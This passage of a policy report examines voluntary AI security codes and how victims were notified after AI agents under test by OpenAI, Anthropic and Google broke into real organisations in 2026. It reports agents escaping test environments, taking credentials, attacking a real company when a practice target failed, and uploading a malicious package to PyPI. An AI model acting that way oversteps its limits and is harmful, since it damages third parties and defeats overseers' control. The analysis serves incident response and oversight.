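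Responsibility for agents is also unsettled among specialists. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop in May 2026 on managing AI incidents, including attacks on AI systems and harm from their malfunction or misuse. NIST, which writes the guidance, announced the resulting report in November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term these agencies now use for advanced AI.) The announcement lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work, so deployers can hardly be blamed for not knowing theirs.

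### What businesses have done with the advice

Support for the Code is easier to measure than use of it. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses to its 2024 call for views. Of the 116 that answered the question on its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 80 per cent agreed and 11 per cent disagreed. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately. Only 32 respondents gave reasons, so the responses don't show how many businesses would prefer mandatory requirements.

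Respondents were less sure that the draft was detailed enough to improve security. Of the 107 who answered, 45 per cent thought it was, 32 per cent thought it wasn't and 23 per cent didn't know. The UK government described the 45 per cent as a majority, although it is less than half. Even among those who said yes, the most common request was for more detail, and the government commissioned the guide in response. Respondents also warned that businesses might not find people with the skills to put the Code into practice.

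These opinions come from people who chose to reply to a consultation. Many responses came from trade bodies, which can support a code even if most of their members will never read it. Among the individuals who replied, the largest group was cybersecurity and IT professionals.

The UK government also commissioned a survey of 350 UK organisations about the security processes they used for AI, and published it in 2024 with the draft Code. The survey predates the final Code, so it can't show whether the Code changed anything. Asking a similar sample the same questions again and comparing the answers would be a cheap way to find out.

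Other evidence measures what companies do, but either covers general security or concerns vendors.

| Evidence | Who was studied | Question | Result | AI security or general? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government call for views, 2024 | 116 people and organisations that chose to reply | Do you support a voluntary code and a global standard? | 80 per cent yes | AI security, but opinion only |
| The same | 107 of them | Is the draft detailed enough? | 45 per cent yes | AI security, but opinion only |
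| Piao and colleagues, 2025 | 264 companies with products that rely on AI | Does the company publish a way to report flaws? | 36 per cent had none | AI vendors; the channel may be a general one |
| ENISA survey, 2026 | IT service providers in the EU | How long do you take to apply critical patches to critical systems? | 45 per cent took more than three months | General |
| Make UK survey | UK manufacturers | Have you or your suppliers had a cyber incident in the past year? | 30 per cent yes, and half of those had a response plan | General |

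Piao and colleagues' finding comes closest to a test of the Code, which requires developers and operators to publish a policy for handling reports of flaws. It shows how far the industry was from meeting that requirement, which is one of the easier ones. But it doesn't show whether the Code had any influence, because the vendors had had at most seven months to react to it and many had no particular reason to follow British advice.

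ENISA's figure is worrying for a different reason, which is that the delays occurred at companies that provide IT services. These companies know how to install a patch and have customers who depend on them. Some probably had good reasons for the delay, such as equipment that they could take offline only during planned maintenance. But if specialists are this slow with a routine task, a retailer with no security staff is unlikely to be quicker at an unfamiliar one, such as reviewing what its AI agent is allowed to do. The figure does not directly measure how quickly businesses secure AI products, and suppliers can repair hosted products themselves.

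This evidence supports one argument for legal duties, that publishing advice doesn't get all businesses to act on it. It doesn't show that legal duties would succeed. Even US federal agencies miss some of their binding deadlines for fixing flaws, and businesses that lack the staff to follow a code would have the same problem complying with a law.

In 2018 Britain published a voluntary code for makers of internet-connected consumer devices, and it later based enforceable security requirements on that code. By contrast, the UK government reports that all the major app store operators are implementing its voluntary code for app stores. Those operators are few enough that officials can talk to each one. AI deployers are more like the device makers, because they are numerous and the government does not know who most of them are. A voluntary code for them will probably not be enough on its own.

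### Between advice and law

Governments and others can put pressure on deployers, or make the work easier for them, without passing a law about AI.

A government can refuse to buy from suppliers that don't follow its guidance. Federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, already require American contractors to implement one of NIST's main catalogues of security controls. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* cites this requirement and predicts that newer NIST guidance on AI will also be written into contracts.

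This shows that governments can use purchasing to make advice compulsory for contractors, but it doesn't show how many attacks this has prevented. The retailer doesn't sell to the government, but its vendor might. If the vendor has to restrict the agent's permissions for a federal customer, it may be cheaper to sell everyone the same restricted version. Or it could keep the safer settings for a more expensive government edition, so purchasing terms help other customers most when they apply to the standard product.

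Guidance can also affect private companies through the courts. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) advises clients that regulators and plaintiffs could start treating NIST's profile as the standard for reasonable care. A customer whose address leaked might then cite the profile in a lawsuit. The risk of such lawsuits may persuade a large company's lawyers to read the profile, but a small retailer without a lawyer will probably hear of it only after being sued.

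Banks and insurers answer to authorities that already inspect their security. In October 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to the companies it supervises to explain how its existing cybersecurity regulation applies to AI. The letter added no new requirements, but the companies had to take it seriously because they already had to assess their risks, oversee outside suppliers and certify every year whether they complied.

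Supervisors can get results from guidance because they know which businesses they supervise and can ask them for evidence that they followed it. This method doesn't extend to ordinary shops, because no equivalent authority inspects their security. A retailer may still benefit if it buys from a vendor whose bank customers have insisted on better controls. There is no good measure yet of how much the New York letter changed banks' use of AI.

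An insurer can ask about security before it sets a price, and it loses money if it asks the wrong questions. Britain's government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme, for example, certifies that an organisation has taken minimum steps against the most common attacks. Smaller British organisations that certify their whole business can get some cyber insurance with the certificate. Certification requires them, among other things, to install serious security updates within 14 days, and many of the IT companies in ENISA's survey take far longer than that.

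British officials say that organisations with the scheme's controls make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. This is the best evidence that any of these methods works, but it probably overstates the effect, because organisations that seek a certificate are likely to be more careful to begin with. The scheme covers general security, such as passwords, updates and firewalls, so a retailer could pass even if its AI agent could email customer records to anyone.

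Insurers could add questions about AI, such as whether an agent can send data outside the company without approval. A shop owner can answer that by asking the integrator, and the answer would help the insurer estimate how large a loss might be. But insurers have little claims history showing how much such a control reduces losses, so at first they would have to guess how large a discount to give for it.

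In a tabletop exercise, people from several organisations talk through an invented incident to find out who would do what. CISA held two on AI in 2024 and drew on them in writing its Playbook. The exercises exposed problems that can go unnoticed in a written plan, but the participants came mainly from government and technology companies. No one has shown that such exercises change what small deployers do.

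The retailer could hold a useful incident exercise with its vendor and integrator in an hour. They might start from a complaint on a Saturday evening that the agent has sent someone's address to a stranger, then work out who can switch the agent off, where the logs are and how long the vendor keeps them. The Code already requires the retailer to test its incident plan, and a sector centre or trade body could write one script and give it to every member.

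**Direct help.** The measures above depend on the business being able to do the work once it has a reason to. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has paid for specialists to help some small charities and legal aid firms put the Cyber Essentials controls in place. A similar specialist visiting the retailer could cover the first week's work on the Code in an afternoon, because they would know to look at the agent's email permission. This help costs the government a lot per business, so it would have to choose those that hold the most sensitive data or get the least help from their suppliers.

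Help for vendors and integrators would reach more deployers for the same money. The UK government argues that developers should build security into their technology. If the vendor limited its agent by default to emailing addresses already on file, every shop that bought it would start with that protection, including those that have never heard of the Code. An integrator could still remove the limit, but only deliberately, and the retailer could ask why.

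## Who is told when an AI agent breaks into another organisation

Safer defaults protect the businesses that buy an agent, but they do much less for an organisation when somebody else's agent gets into its systems. This happened several times in 2026 with agents that frontier developers were testing or training. Those developers had large security teams and detailed records of what their models did, so they were better placed than most companies to warn the organisations affected.

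### Four cases and their dates

| | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare portal | Three organisations entered by Claude models | Three companies entered by a Gemini model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June | Earliest in April; other dates unknown | May |
| Developer discovers it | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July | Unknown |
| Developer notifies the victim | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July; one still not reached on 30 July | Unknown |
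| Public learns of it | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI | By 24 September | 30 July | Unknown |
| Break-in to discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | Unknown |
| Discovery to notice | Same day | At least 29 days | 3 days | Unknown |
| Notice to publication | 1 day | Up to 14 days | 3 days | Unknown |
| Who noticed first | The victim | The developer | The developer | Unknown |

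The Gemini case has too few firm dates to compare with the others. The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Australia's often-quoted figure of 84 days is measured from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email, so the actual delay was 83 days.

### How each victim found out

Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, detected a break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had got into part of the company's production systems and taken credentials. By then it had closed the security holes and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose model was responsible.

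The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity inside its own network. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the same ending, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and they worked out what had happened almost as soon as they shared it.

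OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, agents used leaked keys belonging to Hugging Face users to create material on the platform, and around the same time an OpenAI team saw an agent reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about another test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that an intruder had taken administrator control of an internal service. The company took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the main break-in. OpenAI might have prevented the attack by following up any of these signs.

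Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into its statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of past tests and training. On 10 September it emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems.

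Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and began work on the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the agency didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Australia's handling therefore added nearly two weeks to the four or more that OpenAI had already taken.

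OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay is harder to excuse because the company had already seen the value of prompt contact in July. It published its technical report on Hugging Face on 26 August, with a plan to settle who decides whether to notify affected parties, while Services Australia still knew nothing.

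The three organisations whose systems Claude models entered during Anthropic's tests might never have found out by themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's search of its records, which began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

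In that case and the Medicare case, the developer found the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search old records. Publication can also help people whom the original notice never mentions. Anthropic might not have searched its records if OpenAI had told only Hugging Face.

Outsiders have exposed other cases. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. CNA adds that AI companies disclosed some break-ins only after independent researchers discovered them. Counts based on developers' announcements will therefore leave out some victims.

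### What a victim needs to know

Hugging Face was unusually well prepared, with staff who could run their own AI model to analyse the intrusion. In an extract that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says it reconstructed the attack from the agent's own logs.

Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents had broken in. It couldn't tell whether an attacker had tricked a commercial model or was running a free one, and it had nobody to ask to switch the agents off. If it had known that they came from an OpenAI test, it would have had a contact and a second set of logs. It would also have known that the agents were looking for answers to the test, which would have helped it judge what they were likely to have copied.

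Suppose an agent like this gets into the mid-sized retailer's order system, and the retailer keeps logs for only a month. If the developer notifies the retailer after 83 days, the retailer will no longer have the records to check the developer's account. With an early notice, even a vague one, the retailer could stop deleting its logs in time.

A useful first notice could fit on one page. It would cover when the agent was active, which addresses and accounts it used, what it read or changed, and whether it has stopped. It would also name someone the recipient can phone and provide a way to confirm that the message is genuine. OpenAI included some of this in its email to Services Australia, naming the affected statistics page and saying that the agent had read program files and left a small test file on the server. But the agency's public inbox also attracts hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's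 *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A claim that an AI had broken into Medicare could easily look like one.

Developers could avoid that problem by writing to the national cyber agency at the same time. Services Australia did not inform Australia's cyber agency until 15 September. The agency could have authenticated the message and found the right people within a day or so. Writing to the national agency might also have helped Anthropic contact the organisation it couldn't reach.

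Some victims are harder to identify than others. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude uploaded a malicious package to the public repository PyPI. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, which Anthropic counts among the three victims. Anthropic also told PyPI, but its account doesn't mention notifying the owners of the other 14 systems.

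People whose leaked credentials an agent uses are affected too. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on exposed credentials. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four other services that its agents had used in that incident, plus a few in other tests, and promised to notify the services' owners. The account holders, who need to change their passwords, would then depend on those services to pass the warning on.

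### Testing contractors

Anthropic's three incidents happened in tests that involved Irregular, a contractor that builds practice networks for AI models to attack. A company like this is also a vendor. It sells the developer an environment, decides what the model can connect to, and may hold network logs that the developer doesn't have. The developer controls the model and its instructions, and sees the transcript.

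Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access. Anthropic told Claude it had none, but the practice machines were connected. In one test, Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. When Claude had trouble reaching the practice target, it attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic acknowledges that it would have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand or to watch the tests as they ran, and that both companies could have read their records more carefully.

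As with the retailer's agent, the relevant knowledge is split between organisations. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, the same day it notified the victims. A contractor that tests models for several developers could repeat the same mistake for each of them, so the developer should tell the contractor as soon as it suspects a shared fault. The contractor can then check its other clients' tests.

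The contractor may also be the first to notice a break-in, but its customer, the developer, may not want publicity, and a confidentiality clause may forbid the contractor to contact the victim. The contract should let the contractor warn the victim if the developer hasn't done so within a few days. It should also specify who checks the connections, who keeps the logs and who can stop a test. Anthropic says it will examine its testing vendors more rigorously, but a contract term would protect victims only if other developers adopted it too.

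So far, the public account of these incidents comes mainly from Anthropic. When Anthropic published it, Irregular was still investigating, and Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### Which remedy would have shortened which delay

The most direct remedy is to require developers to tell the victim. The EU's 24-hour rule doesn't require this for victims such as Services Australia, which was not a user of OpenAI's agent. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days before the email. It would have changed little for Hugging Face or the organisations that Anthropic contacted, since the developers told them within about three days of discovery.

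California's 2025 law SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's definition mainly covers physical injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposes files but hurts nobody would often fall outside the definition. SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to tell the victim, and it exempts the reports from public records requests.

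A bill in Congress, described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, would create a federal version. Developers of the most capable models would report dangerous activity, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight, to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it. The department would have 48 hours to inform leaders in Congress of the most serious cases. The US government would learn of incidents quickly, but its officials would still have to tell the Australian government.

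President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for incident reports from AI developers on 12 November, according to CNA. It also discussed how to get critical infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, which overlaps with the protections in CISA 2015. Such protection helps when the victim notices the attack first, as Hugging Face did. The task force has not yet decided who must receive developers' reports or when the reporting deadline starts to run, and the Medicare case suggests that both are important.

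The investigations board proposed in the ROOT CAUSE Act would get involved much later. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the bill on 18 November. The board would examine major incidents that affect American organisations, so it might never look at the Medicare portal. A majority of its members would have to vote to open a case.

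Boards of this kind are slow. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that air crash investigations can take years. In R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*, Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official, argued that "the timelines alone" made a cyber equivalent of the US air crash investigators almost impossible. This is a strong objection to relying on a board to warn people, but an investigation can also correct the record. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the 27 June alert and the compromise found on 5 July, when OpenAI could have stopped its tests.

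A board that chose its own dates could ask why the tests continued, but it would need the power to get answers. A rival Senate bill from the Democrat Edward Markey would provide that through an independent five-member board, which ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says could issue subpoenas and publish its findings. The board would also take anonymous reports of near misses, which could include a test in which an agent nearly got out of its test environment. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* says the bill responds to criticism that AI companies largely investigate themselves. The federal government previously had a Cyber Safety Review Board of experts from government and industry, and ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that four Democratic senators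 have asked for its return.

| Remedy | Delay it would have shortened | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to tell the victim within 72 hours | Medicare: notice by 15 August, not 10 September | A contact who reads the message |
| Report to California under SB 53 | Medicare: a report by 27 August | The law covering the break-in, and officials passing on the warning |
| Report to the Commerce Department within seven days | Medicare: a report by 19 August | The same |
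| The task force's standards | Unknown | Standards that nobody has published |
| Investigations board | None of the notices to victims | Access to records, and time |
| Weekly search of test records | Medicare: discovery up to 47 days sooner; Anthropic's earliest case: 78 to 107 days sooner | A search that recognises a real target |

The remedy in the last row would have saved the most time, though politicians are mainly debating others. In the two cases with long delays, most of the delay came before the developer knew of the break-in, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened it. Such a deadline could even give developers a reason not to look for break-ins. A duty to notify would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor agents that can reach the internet or are supposed to be blocked from it.

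### When early publication does harm

A public announcement can expose a flaw before it is fixed. If OpenAI had announced the Medicare break-in on 12 August, anyone could have tried the same portal before Services Australia repaired it. The released messages show that officials worried OpenAI would go public before the government was ready.

The Hugging Face case also involved the software company JFrog, because the agents had got out of OpenAI's test environment through a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's package-management tool, Artifactory. OpenAI mentioned the flaw publicly on 21 July but didn't name the tool until 28 July. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that by then JFrog's release notes for a new version listed eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. It is reasonable to hold back a product's name for a week to give its other customers a chance to update.

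Early accounts can also be wrong or misleading. OpenAI first described one of the models involved as "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for release.

Requiring developers to warn people on suspicion increases the risk of false alarms. If an automatic search of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce about 141 false alarms alongside the six real cases. A retailer that received one might shut down its ordering system needlessly and ignore the next warning. But Anthropic went from its first suspicious transcripts to three confirmed incidents in a day, so a short check before giving notice need not turn into a month's investigation.

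The victim should still be told within days, with the uncertain parts marked as uncertain. The victim is usually the one who can fix the vulnerability, and a private message doesn't reveal it to attackers. OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", although the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. A slow track makes sense for technical details that will be made public, but not for notifying the victim.

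The developer shouldn't decide alone how long the public waits, because it has its own reputation to protect. A rule could require publication once the victim has fixed the flaw, or after a set period, such as the 45 days CISA already uses when vendors don't respond. A national cyber agency could extend the period if the flaw was still dangerous. Under this rule, the people who ran the German wiki, and anyone else with a similar site, would not have had to rely on Reuters to find out.
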